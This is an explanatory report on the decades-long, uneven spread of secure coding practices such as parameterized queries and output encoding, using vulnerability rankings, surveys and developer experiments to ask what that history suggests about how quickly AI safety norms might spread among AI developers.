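# The slow spread of secure coding among programmers, and what it suggests about AI safety norms

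## What secure coding is and why it is compared with AI safety

Secure coding is the practice of writing software so that an attacker cannot make it do things its owner did not intend. A flaw that lets an attacker do this is called a vulnerability, and a few well-understood kinds recur. Programmers have had reliable remedies for the most common kinds for two decades or more, yet many still write code with these flaws. People who work on AI safety are interested in this gap because they want a set of precautions to become ordinary practice among AI developers. Secure coding provides nearly thirty years of evidence on how long such a change can take.

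In March 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI complained in CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* that software makers were still shipping products with one such flaw, SQL injection, although it had been widely known for twenty years and effective remedies existed. A criminal campaign against a single file-transfer product prompted the alert. The campaign affected 2,769 organizations and almost 95 million people, according to a count by the security firm Emsisoft cited in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

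### One vulnerability in full

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in SQL, a language of short commands. Take a login form with two boxes, one for a name and one for a password. Behind it, a programmer has written this line, in which the plus signs join pieces of text into a single command:

```
db.run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'")
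```

When a visitor types `alice` and `rosebud`, the database receives:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'rosebud'
```

The database returns every row of the user table that fits the condition, and the program lets the visitor in if at least one row comes back. (Well-built systems store passwords in scrambled form, a detail the example leaves out.) All of this works until somebody types a quotation mark. Suppose an attacker who does not know Alice's password enters `' OR 'a'='a` in the password box. The command becomes:

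```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = '' OR 'a'='a'
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the password early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so a row matches if it has Alice's name and an empty password, or if the letter a equals the letter a. The second condition is always true, so every row matches. The program gets rows back and opens the account.

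The trick comes from *CWE-89*, an entry in the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry uses a search page as its example and also describes variants. Most databases treat two hyphens as the start of a comment and ignore whatever follows, so an attacker can type `alice' --` as the name to remove the password check from the command. Some databases also accept several commands at once, so an attacker can add a semicolon and a DELETE command to empty the table.

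The repair is a parameterized query, a database command that keeps the user's text apart from the command itself:

```
db.run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?", name, password)
```

The programmer writes the whole command first, with question marks where the values will go, and hands over the values separately. The command's structure is settled before the visitor's text arrives. If the attacker now enters `' OR 'a'='a`, the database looks for a user whose password is exactly those characters and finds nobody.

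The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes free security advice for programmers, describes this style as simple to write and easier to understand than joining strings. The two lines above support this, since the safe one is shorter. But a question mark can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so OWASP advises choosing those names from a fixed list. The database must also support the feature. MySQL, a database common on websites, has done so only since 2004, according to the fuller text of the agencies' alert, which the American Hospital Association reposted as *FBI, H-ISAC TLP Clear Secure by Design Alert* (2024).

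Programmers have often used other defenses. Some strip dangerous characters from the input, but this stores a customer called O'Reilly under the wrong name, and MITRE regards lists of forbidden characters as full of loopholes. Others put a special mark before each dangerous character so that the database reads it as plain text. OWASP strongly discourages relying on this method because it varies between databases and isn't guaranteed to work. A programmer can use either defense and sincerely believe that the vulnerability is fixed.

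### Cross-site scripting and memory errors

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is much the same mistake, made in a web page instead of a database command. A site takes text from one visitor and puts it in a page sent to others without neutralizing the characters that browsers treat as code. If someone posts a forum comment containing a program, every reader's browser runs that program with the forum's own privileges. In the most common attack, according to MITRE's *CWE-79*, the program sends the attacker the reader's session cookie, which the site uses to recognize a logged-in user, and the attacker can then pose as that reader. The main remedy is output encoding, in which the site converts each special character into a code for displaying it. For example, it sends `<` as `&lt;`, and the browser shows the sign without treating it as code. Filtering the input works no better here than with SQL, since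 a filter that removes `<` also damages harmless text such as `<3`. Encoding is harder to get right than a parameterized query, though, because the correct form depends on whether the text appears in the body of the page, in a web address or inside a script.

Memory errors arise at a lower level. In C and C++, the languages used for much of the world's system software, a program can reserve memory for some data, but the programmer must check that the data fits. If a program reserves 64 bytes for a name and copies in 200 without checking, the extra bytes overwrite the neighboring memory. This is called a buffer overflow. The overwritten memory may hold the address of the next instruction to run, so an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully can make the machine run code of his choosing. A related error is using memory after the program has released it. According to *Software Memory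 Safety* (2023), a guide from the US National Security Agency, Microsoft attributed 70 percent of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018 to errors of this kind. Memory-safe languages such as Python, Java and Rust make the checks automatically, and CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) recommends adopting them as the most comprehensive protection. The protection is incomplete because most of these languages let a programmer switch the checks off for special purposes, and programs written in them often call older libraries written in C.

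The remedies differ in how much work they take. A parameterized query takes one line of code. Output encoding requires care wherever a page prints someone's text, unless a library handles it. Removing memory errors from an existing C program can mean rewriting the program. In CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* on buffer overflows, CISA and the FBI call them "unforgivable defects", but they acknowledge how much work a rewrite takes and recommend a phased plan that begins with new code. The work involved therefore partly explains why memory errors persist. SQL injection is a better test of how slowly a habit spreads because its remedy takes so little work.

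### Knowing a rule, following it, and having no choice

The claim that secure coding has spread, or has failed to, can mean several things that are easy to run together.

One way secure coding can spread is for programmers to learn the rule. The agencies complained in 2024 that this had happened long ago and had not been enough.

Programmers can know the rule and still not follow it, especially on a busy day with nobody checking. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 LessWrong forum post by a security tester who writes as elspood, describes an organization that hired the author every year to attack its systems. Every year the author reported the same XSS flaw in the same web form. The developers responded each time with a more elaborate filter against the latest attack, never with output encoding. They knew about the flaw and which field it was in, but they may not have known the right rule, since elspood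 also recalls that the industry went through many failed fixes before people understood what a correct one looked like.

Employers can also compel developers to follow security rules. One company where elspood worked threatened to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it, which gave developers there a strong reason to comply whatever they thought of the rule.

Finally, a tool can take the decision away from the programmer. According to elspood, buffer overflows disappeared from web applications because programmers there no longer had access to the functions that manage memory. CISA likewise says that a programmer who uses a memory-safe language "cannot introduce" this kind of flaw. The software is safer even if the programmer has never heard of a buffer overflow.

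In this report, a secure coding norm is a practice that programmers follow *and expect of each other*. Knowing about the practice is not enough, and a private habit does not quite qualify either. The clearest sign of a norm is that a reviewer sends back a colleague's database query because it was built by joining strings, though no manual requires this, and the colleague is slightly embarrassed. Norms can begin as obedience under threat, but that obedience becomes a norm only if it would continue without the threat. A tool that allows only the secure practice makes the norm unnecessary for the programmers who use it, but someone still has to choose the tool. If engineers come to expect new projects to start in a memory-safe language, that expectation is also a norm, but far fewer people need to hold it.

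The distinction affects how to read the evidence. SQL injection could become rarer because programmers have better habits, employers are stricter or a library builds the queries automatically, and a count of flaws would not show which.

### The state of practice in 1996

*Source Code Review Guidelines* (Shostack, 1996) gives an unusually good view of the starting point. In the mid-1990s Adam Shostack worked for a bank, in a group that reviewed other teams' programs before they could run on the firewall, the barrier between the bank's network and the internet. The guidelines described what the reviewers would look for. Programs should define the input they expect and reject everything else, because lists of bad characters "are rarely complete". Programmers should avoid certain C functions, such as `strcpy` and `sprintf`, that copy text without checking its length. If the reviewers could not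 agree, they would give the least favorable verdict that all of them could accept. The bank had a great deal to lose, and its mandatory review was compulsion of the kind described above.

In *25 Years in Application Security*, Shostack (2022) recalls that he put the guidelines online to get feedback because practical advice was so scarce. The only book material he remembers is one chapter in a Unix security manual, and OWASP did not exist until five years after he posted them. The reading list at the end of the guidelines also reflects this scarcity. It includes a web security FAQ, a primer on writing safe web scripts, a checklist from an Australian response team and, because nothing closer was available, guidelines for reviewing the code of nuclear power plants. Some of the other entries were added in later edits, which continued until 2000.

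Tools were no more advanced. Static analysis, the automatic checking of source code without running it, meant using lint, a general-purpose checker for sloppy C. The first analyzers built for security did not exist yet, so Shostack used a large script of his own to search programs for calls to dangerous functions. Some people understood safe coding, he writes, but it was "an unreasonably dark art" and a long way from commercial practice. Advice spread from person to person. In April 1998, when a subscriber to the security mailing list Bugtraq recommended a magazine article on writing secure software, Shostack replied in *Re: Article on writing secure software* (1998) with a link to his guidelines, subject to the moderator's approval.

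This is one practitioner's view from one large bank. He describes his colleagues as well ahead of their time, so ordinary practice was probably worse. His recollection that mainstream languages had no memory safety in 1996 may be exaggerated, since his own guidelines have a section on Perl, which manages memory for the programmer. The document from that time does support what he says about the scarcity of advice and tools.

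The guidelines also show that the spread of secure coding can't be measured from the same date for every flaw. Buffer overflows already had a known cause and a list of functions to avoid. SQL injection is absent from the guidelines; Shostack dates it to 1998 and counts it, with XSS, among the attacks his group never considered. Even so, the rule about expected input would have stopped much of it, because a login name limited to letters and digits can't contain a quotation mark.

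### The question for AI safety

Twenty-six years passed between 1998 and the agencies' 2024 alert, and CISA says others had been calling flaws like SQL injection unforgivable since at least 2007. The known remedy fits on one line, yet it took decades to become a habit and still isn't one everywhere. By analogy, an AI safety norm is a practice that AI developers follow, and expect of each other, to prevent serious harm from their systems, such as testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before release. If these norms spread as slowly as secure coding did, the outlook is bleak. Whether they will depends on whether ignorance, awkward tools, weak incentives or something else delayed secure coding.

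Writers who have compared the two fields draw different lessons. elspood concludes from two decades of insecure software that aligning advanced AI with human intentions will be even harder. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, the lawyer Stewart Baker calls security standards and testing "at best a partial success" and uses their history to anticipate how AI standards will succeed and fail. Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025), in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, find evidence in cybersecurity that guardrails can speed innovation. In Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation Learnings from Cybersecurity*, Tori Westerhoff of Microsoft's AI Red Team takes the field's shared language for risk as a model for AI security.

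## How far secure practices have spread and how long it took

When the agencies complained about SQL injection in 2024, the flaw had been public for twenty-six years. After a flaw is published, somebody has to find a remedy that works, and the field has to recognize it as the right one. Programmers then have to use it in new code, and somebody has to replace the existing code. If most of the twenty-six years passed after a remedy was found, the field had the ideas and people didn't use them, which is a worse sign for anyone who hopes that good advice spreads by itself than a shortage of ideas would be.

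### SQL injection and cross-site scripting, stage by stage

SQL injection persisted long after most programmers had a remedy, parameterized queries. Shostack dates the flaw to 1998, and Java's standard database interface included parameterized queries in 1997. Database makers had a reason to offer them that was unrelated to security, since a database saves time by working out the structure of a command once and then running it thousands of times with different values. MySQL, a free database that a great many programmers of small websites relied on, didn't offer them until 2004. Even these programmers lacked the remedy for only six of the twenty-six years from 1998 to 2024, and many didn't use it during the other twenty.

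The history of XSS is less clear. The CERT Coordination Center, a security response team at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first widely read warning in February 2000, and its guidance for web developers already mentioned encoding output as well as filtering it. Encoding was the better fix, but much of the industry preferred filtering for years, which fits the failed fixes that elspood recalls. Filters can mislead developers because a filter does stop the attack that prompted it, and the developer who wrote it sees the test pass and moves on.

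That argument has no clear end date, and traces of it remain. In an article on the flaws of 2025, The Stack, a technology news site, gave HTML sanitisation as its example of how to avoid XSS. Sanitising, which strips the dangerous parts out of a text, is the right tool when a site lets visitors write formatted text, but encoding is simpler and safer for a name or a plain comment. XSS has therefore persisted partly because agreement on a remedy came slowly. That explains much less of the persistence of SQL injection, which is a clearer example of programmers being slow to adopt a known remedy.

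Old code adds further delay, because the maker must repair the program and its users must then install the repair. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to SecurityWeek (2026), 94 of the flaws CISA added in 2025 dated from 2024 or earlier, and the oldest was a 2007 flaw in Microsoft Office. The catalogue includes flaws that attackers used in the past, so the listing doesn't prove that anyone was still exploiting the Office flaw in 2025, but it does suggest that old flaws can stay relevant for many years.

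Some vulnerabilities are never fixed. WordPress is free software for running websites, and outside developers extend it with tens of thousands of add-ons called plugins. At the end of 2025, 905 vulnerabilities in WordPress software had no fix, according to the *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from the security company Wordfence, which advised site owners to consider removing the affected software. But security can sometimes improve while most of the old code stays in place, as it did in Google's Android phone system, where memory errors fell after engineers changed the programming language they used for new code.

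### What the yearly ranking of flaws counts

The most often cited evidence of slow uptake is MITRE's yearly ranking of software weaknesses. The *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting (XSS) first and SQL injection second. For this edition, MITRE analyzed the 39,080 entries, called CVEs, published in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities between June 2024 and June 2025, and sorted them by the kind of mistake behind each one. The list came out in December 2025, and MITRE had announced no newer list on its *News & Events* page (2026) as of the page's last update on October 28, 2026.

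Several kinds of flaw on the 2025 list were also on the first one, from 2009. Joe Jarzombek (2025) picked out five of them in an email the day after MITRE published the new list: XSS, SQL injection, operating-system command injection, cross-site request forgery and a broad category called improper input validation. Command injection is the same mistake as SQL injection, except that the attacker's text ends up in a command to the operating system. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Jarzombek asked when, after sixteen years of publicity, shipping one of these flaws becomes negligence. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) identifies him as the founding representative of the US Department of Homeland Security, which paid for the classification.

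His comparison is fair as far as it goes, but he points out himself that the 2009 list recorded a consensus of researchers and used no scores. The present list rests on a formula, which MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) sets out:

```
score = frequency × severity × 100

frequency = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)
severity  = (average severity − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
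```

The count is the number of CVEs that come from a given kind of mistake, and severity is rated on a standard scale that runs up to 10. Both are rescaled to between 0 and 1 before they are multiplied.

The scores, reported in *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026) from the Japanese trade publication @IT, are enough for a rough estimate of how common each flaw is. XSS scored 60.38 and SQL injection 28.72. XSS is almost certainly the most frequent flaw, so its frequency is 1 and its severity must be about 0.60. SQL injection is usually the more serious of the two, so its severity is between 0.60 and 1, and its frequency is between 0.29 and 0.48. That means there were roughly three to five published SQL injection flaws for every ten XSS flaws.

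The formula does not include how many programmers avoided the flaw. Suppose that ten thousand plugins exist and 5 percent of them contain SQL injection. Researchers who examine a thousand plugins will find about 50 flaws. If they examine four thousand the next year, they will find about 200, four times as many, even if programmers' habits have not changed.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of cross-site scripting (XSS) entries rose by more than 3,000 between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and SQL injection entries by almost 1,000. MITRE attributes the increases to the growth of the whole vulnerability catalogue, a change in scoring and less complete classification data the year before. By November 2026 the catalogue had gained more than 100,000 entries that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées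 en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), which cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers credits AI-assisted searching with most of the increase. A good part of it probably reflects better searching of existing code.

The catalogue also rarely includes flaws found in software that a company writes for its own use. Alec Summers, who leads the project at MITRE, mentions many such cases in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026). A bank's internal programs of the kind Shostack reviewed would be almost absent from the catalogue, whether good or bad.

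Even the list's order depends on how finely MITRE divides the flaws. In earlier years it folded narrow categories into broader ones, but it stopped in 2025. Three kinds of buffer overflow then entered the list as separate items, and out-of-bounds write, the broader error of writing past the end of reserved memory, fell from second place to fifth. SQL injection rose from third to second, perhaps partly because MITRE had split up out-of-bounds write. Each score is roughly a count multiplied by an average, so the scores of related categories can be added. Out-of-bounds write and the three overflows total about 30.6, slightly more than SQL injection, though some flaws may be counted twice.

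The classification is imperfect. MITRE picked out 9,468 entries whose classification looked vague or doubtful and asked the 281 organizations that had published them to check. It received answers for 2,459 entries.

Thousands of new entries for SQL injection and XSS in a single year are strong evidence that both flaws are still common in software that people use. But the entries don't show whether 5 percent or 50 percent of programmers write these flaws, or whether that share is falling.

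### Small plugins and the flaws that attackers use

Much of the XSS total comes from WordPress plugins. The catalogue gained 48,185 entries in 2025, including over 8,000 for XSS, according to an analysis by Cisco's Jerry Gamblin that The Stack reported. Patrick Garrity, a security researcher, told The Stack that the XSS entries came mostly from WordPress plugins and older vulnerabilities. Patchstack, a company that specializes in the security of WordPress plugins, assigned the most entries of any organization, 7,007, while Microsoft came sixth.

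A rough check supports a weaker version of his claim. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists 729 XSS flaws and 109 SQL injection flaws in WordPress software in the third quarter of 2025. If that quarter was typical, WordPress software had about 2,900 XSS flaws and 440 SQL injection flaws in the year. The XSS figure is a little over a third of the total. The ratio worked out from MITRE's scores implies roughly 2,300 to 3,800 SQL injection entries a year overall, so WordPress would account for between a tenth and a fifth of them. These figures mix two databases and slightly different periods, so only their orders of magnitude are reliable.

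Some of the remaining SQL injection is in small practice projects. The 2026 entries under MITRE's number for the flaw include a laundry system, a blog site, a car rental system and an online shopping portal, many of them from websites that give such projects away. Each gets its own entry, just as a flaw in software supplied to a bank would. But serious products still have the flaw too. The same listing has two entries for GLPI, a program organizations use to manage their computers, and an attacker could exploit one of those flaws without logging in.

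In 2024 Patchstack counted 7,633 new flaws in WordPress plugins, 326 in themes (which control a site's appearance) and seven in the core, WordPress's central program, according to SecurityWeek's *8,000 New WordPress Vulnerabilities Reported in 2024* (2025). The comparison flatters the core somewhat, since it is one program and there are tens of thousands of plugins, which typically had fewer than seven flaws each. But the core's low figure is still impressive, because far more people inspect it and a flaw in it would expose every WordPress site at once.

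The number of plugin flaws found also depends partly on how hard people look for them. Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) lists 8,223 published flaws for 2024, about 68 percent more than in 2023, and plugin authors can't have become that much more careless in a year. The flaws are still real, and any visitor to a site could exploit 57 percent of the WordPress flaws that Patchstack's *2025 mid-year WordPress vulnerability report* (2025) covers for the first half of 2025. A single-digit percentage were SQL injection flaws, which Patchstack attributed to raw queries and misuse of the library that should have prevented injection. Site owners can't count on their hosting company to catch what the plugin author missed. In a test of popular hosts for Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026), the hosts' defenses blocked only 26 percent of attacks.

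MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) applies the same formula to 182 entries in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In this ranking, XSS drops from first place to tenth, and SQL injection leaves the top ten.

| Kind of flaw | Rank among published flaws | Known exploited flaws | Rank among exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 7 | 10 |
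| SQL injection | 2 | 4 | below 10 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3 | 0 | below 10 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Use of memory after release | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 20 | 1 |

About one in 215 of all flaws published in that period reached CISA's catalogue, compared with roughly one in a thousand XSS flaws.

The table can't establish that programmers have driven SQL injection out of important software and that it survives mainly in hobby projects, though this is probably partly true. Attackers favor flaws that let them run their own commands on a machine, as command injection and memory errors often do. MITRE adds that scanning tools find some kinds of flaw more easily than others, which inflates their published counts, and that defenders fail to notice some kinds of attack. MITRE's example is request forgery, where part of the attack happens outside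 the victim organization's network. Much XSS takes place in a reader's browser and may be undercounted for a similar reason. The table also counts flaws rather than victims, and the file-transfer campaign behind the 2024 alert showed that the two can differ.

The command injection result also doesn't fit a simple story of progress. Command injection, the most exploited flaw on the list, comes from joining a user's text to a command, the same mistake that parameterized queries prevent in SQL. It was also on the 2009 list. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes a CISA review of 2024 and 2025 that reaches a similar conclusion by another route. The review found that 41.5 percent of entries in the catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been on the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Attackers still rely largely on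 familiar mistakes, though SQL injection and XSS make up a small part of what they exploit.

### The diffusion curve

To say how fast a practice spread, one needs the share of programmers who follow it at several dates. Plotted against time, such shares often form a stretched S, which researchers call a diffusion curve. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

```
p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))
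```

Here p is the share that has adopted the practice in year t, t0 is the year in which the share reaches one half, and r sets the speed. The formula is based on the assumption that people pick up a practice from others who already have it, so the share grows at a rate of r × p × (1 − p). Growth is slow at first because there are few people to learn from. It peaks at the halfway point and slows again when few people have yet to adopt the practice.

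A convenient measure of speed is the time adoption takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The formula implies that the ratio of adopters to non-adopters, p/(1 − p), equals e^(r(t − t0)). This ratio grows 81-fold, from 1/9 at 10 percent adoption to 9 at 90 percent, so the rise takes ln(81)/r, or about 4.39/r.

In a 2024 Linux Foundation survey, 73 percent of developers claimed to be familiar with secure software development. There is no comparable figure for 2002, so the 10 percent used here is an assumption and the result is only illustrative. With these figures, the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar developers rises from 0.11 in 2002 to 2.70 in 2024, a factor of about 24. Dividing ln(24.3) by 22 years gives a growth rate r of about 0.145 per year, which means going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 30 years.

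| Assumed share in 2002 | r | Years from 10% to 90% | Year in which the share reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.179 | 25 | 2031 |
| 10% | 0.145 | 30 | 2032 |
| 20% | 0.108 | 41 | 2035 |

Estimates of how long the spread takes vary by sixteen years, depending on a guess about 2002 that nobody can check. The estimated date of 90 percent familiarity varies much less, because all three curves pass through the same point in 2024. The spread takes a generation under any of these assumptions.

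Familiarity is also the wrong thing to measure, because it tends to overstate practice. Developers who have heard of a rule may not follow it, and few people like to admit in a survey that they don't know how to do part of their job. People who answer a survey about security are also probably more interested in it than those who don't. If only half of the 73 percent follow the practices they claim to know, the 2024 figure for practice is 36.5 percent. If the 2002 figure was 10 percent, the 10-to-90 time becomes about 59 years. Halving the 2002 figure as well, to 5 percent, gives about 40 years.

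Flaws can remain common even when adoption is high, partly because one lapse is enough to make an application vulnerable. Suppose a programmer uses parameterized queries 99 times out of 100 and writes an application with 200 queries. If the lapses are independent, the chance that at least one query is unsafe is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. A survey would rightly count this programmer as an adopter, even though a scanner would probably find the flaw.

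The curve rests on two assumptions that fit secure coding badly. The first is that everybody eventually adopts the practice. But beginners join the profession every year and have to learn the rule, so the share may level off well below 100 percent. The second is that people learn from each other at a steady rate. When a popular tool makes the safe method automatic, the code of thousands of programmers can improve within a release or two, regardless of what they have learned. The example therefore gives a sense of scale but is not reliable as a forecast.

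### Applications under a scanner

A better measure would examine a large number of programs every year and report what share contain a given flaw. The public catalogue can't provide that share because it doesn't record how many programs were examined. The closest measure is the yearly *State of Software Security* report from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. The sixteenth edition (Veracode, 2026) draws on 1.6 million applications from businesses, commercial software makers, outsourcing firms and open-source projects.

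Veracode uses "security debt" for flaws that organizations leave open for a long time, in serious cases more than a year. It found such debt in 82 percent of organizations, an 11 percent increase that implies a figure of about 74 percent the year before. In 60 percent of those organizations, some of the debt was critical. Flaws that were both severe and easy to exploit became 36 percent more common. Veracode also reports that organizations had fewer flaws overall and fixed them slightly faster. Chris Wysopal, the company's chief security evangelist, says the backlog is growing because programmers now write so much code that new flaws appear faster than teams can fix them.

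If he is right, habits can improve while the number of flaws in use grows. A team that halves its rate of mistakes but triples its output produces 50% more flaws. The backlog would then mostly reflect old code and how much time managers allow for repairs, and would be weak evidence of whether programmers know how to write a secure query.

Veracode collected the data from its own customers. Organizations that pay for scanning already care about security more than most, so the average outside the sample is probably worse. The mix of customers also changes from year to year, which can create a false trend. And because Veracode sells help with the problem it describes, it has a commercial reason to report a large backlog. The figures are most useful as a lower bound. In 2026, more than four in five organizations that had bought a scanner had old flaws they hadn't fixed.

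These customers and WordPress plugin developers are largely different groups. A large firm can employ security specialists, buy scanners and refuse to release code that fails a check. A free plugin may be the work of one person in the evenings, and often nobody else reads the code before it reaches other people's websites. A single adoption curve for "programmers" would average the two groups and misrepresent both. It's plausible that parameterized queries are close to universal in the best-run firms but used by only a minority of the smallest developers, though none of these sources compares the two groups directly.

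The groups are connected because large firms build on other people's code. Third-party libraries and open-source components account for 66 percent of the most dangerous and longest-lived flaws in Veracode's data. A company can train all its programmers and check every line they write, and still ship a flaw from a library maintained by an unpaid volunteer elsewhere.

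## What education and training changed

Teaching is the most direct way to change how people write code, but it reduces flaws only if universities or employers offer it, programmers learn from it, and they remember what they learned while busy with something else. Many programmers are never taught secure coding. In experiments, people also failed to use what they knew, and a single sentence from a client did a lot to correct that.

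### Security in the degree

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society publish joint guidelines for computer science degrees roughly once a decade. The 2013 edition was the first to treat security as its own subject area, fifteen years after SQL injection became public, and the 2023 edition kept it. The guidelines are only recommendations. Accreditation, in which an outside body approves a degree, is more demanding. Laurie Williams of North Carolina State University said on a June 2022 panel that US accreditation criteria require security throughout the computer science curriculum. *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)* (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) contains the transcript.

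A count from 2021 gives a much worse impression. Of the 24 computer science schools that U.S. News ranked highest, only the University of California San Diego required undergraduates to learn about security. *Secure Software Development Education 2024 Survey* (Gerosa, Wheeler and Hendrick, 2024) cites the figure from the blog of AppSecEngineer, which sells security training. Both claims could be true. A department can satisfy an accreditor with a few lectures spread over other courses, which a count of compulsory security courses would miss, and accreditation is voluntary. The 24 top-ranked schools are also an unrepresentative sample, so the count is weak evidence of the share of all graduates who have studied security.

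Trent Jaeger of Pennsylvania State University told the same panel about a software security class he had taught to final-year students. They knew the buzzwords and some of the attacks in the news. But when he had them write, break and fix programs, they happily used `strcpy`, a C function Shostack's guidelines had warned against in 1996, before most of them were born. This is one class at one university, and Jaeger thinks education has improved "slowly, albeit surely".

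Even a perfect curriculum would take a long time to change the profession. Suppose every university had adopted the 2013 guidelines at once, a degree takes four years and a career lasts thirty. The first class taught entirely under the guidelines would have graduated in 2017. If the profession stayed the same size, each new class would replace a thirtieth of it, and the ten classes up to 2026 would make up a third of working programmers. A growing profession would change faster, but many programmers never take a computer science degree.

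### What programmers report knowing

Most programmers learn about security mainly outside formal education. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, and its Open Source Security Foundation collected 398 valid survey responses from software professionals in March and April 2024. Only 24 percent named formal education as a main way they had learned secure development, while 74 percent named self-study and 69 percent named experience on the job. Gerosa and colleagues report that 27 percent of software developers were unfamiliar with secure development, compared with 16 percent of security staff and nearly 40 percent of the people who run systems. These figures count anyone who answered "somewhat familiar" as unfamiliar.

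| Years of experience | Unfamiliar, by years in software development | Unfamiliar, by years in secure development |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 75% | 72% |
| 1 to 2 | 72% | 47% |
| 3 to 5 | 32% | 19% |
| 6 to 10 | 28% | 8% |
| 11 to 15 | 22% | 12% |
| 16 to 20 | 24% | 4% |
| More than 20 | 20% | 4% |

In its press release on the survey, the Linux Foundation (2024) said that it takes at least five years of on-the-job experience to reach a minimum level of familiarity with secure development. The table doesn't support that for a typical person. More than half of those with one or two years in secure development already called themselves familiar with it, as did four in five of those with three to five years. The share reached nine in ten only among those with more than five years. The table also compares different people at one point in time, so some of the increase may come from uninterested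 people leaving the field.

Half the respondents named lack of awareness and training as a major obstacle, second only to lack of time, which 58 percent named. The figure for developers alone was 38 percent, apparently lower mainly because it counts people who skipped the question, while the overall figure does not. With those people included, the overall figure is about 41 percent. The 73 percent figure for data scientists probably represents eight people, since the percentages for that group all fit a total of eleven.

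All of this is self-reported, and people who know little about security are poor judges of how much they know. Gerosa and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by the training company Secure Code Warrior in which 89 percent of developers said they had received sufficient training. When the company asked about specifics, most admitted that they weren't familiar with common vulnerabilities. OpenSSF also offers a free course and has an interest in finding that people need one.

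Surveys that ask more specific questions give less encouraging results. Gasiba, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?*, surveyed 194 industry developers between March and September 2020, showing each one three common weaknesses in their main programming language. On average, 71 percent knew of the weakness and 71 percent understood what an attacker could do with it, but only 49 percent said they could recognize it in code and 50 percent that they could avoid writing it. Most of the others answered "unsure". Of the 37 who mainly wrote Python, 20 knew of cross-site scripting and 12 said they knew how to write code without it.

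The survey's first author works at Siemens and designs training games, and the team set out to make a case for training. They recruited participants partly through their own contacts and social media. But recruitment is unlikely to explain the gap between the 71 percent and the 50 percent, because the same people answered both questions. Developers learn from news stories that a flaw exists and is dangerous, but they learn much less about how to write the safe code.

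### Experiments on storing passwords

Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn spent several years testing what people do when nobody mentions security, which surveys can't show. They used one small task, storing users' passwords.

A well-designed site stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the two results. Attackers who steal the database can still hash millions of common passwords and look for matches. The site therefore adds a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that attackers can't compute the hashes in advance. It also uses a slow function such as bcrypt, so that each guess takes longer. Older functions such as MD5 are a poor choice because they are fast.

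*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 20 computer science students had up to eight hours to write the registration and login code for a university social network. The researchers told half the students to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about how easy it is to use Java frameworks, which are bodies of ready-made code on which programmers build applications. Half of each group worked with Spring, a framework that includes a function to salt and hash passwords. The others had to salt and hash the passwords themselves. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) added 20 more students.

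Of the 20 students told to store passwords securely, 12 achieved some level of security. None of the other 20 did, although two tried and gave up. Students' knowledge of security was a poor predictor of whether their code was secure. Some who understood security well didn't apply it, and some who knew very little handed in secure code.

Students might not bother with security when no real user is at risk, and 15 of the 28 who failed said they would have done better for a real employer. For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) therefore posed as a start-up that had lost its only developer. They hired 43 freelancers through an online marketplace, for €100 or €200 each, to finish the registration code of a site for sharing sports photos. They excluded one freelancer who suspected a study, leaving 42 for the comparison.

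| Group | Told to store passwords securely | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Students, any security | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers, any security in the first submission | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers, a score of at least 5 out of 7 | 6 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

The researchers counted even an unsalted MD5 hash as secure. The last row is a recount using a stricter standard, based on their scores for each participant.

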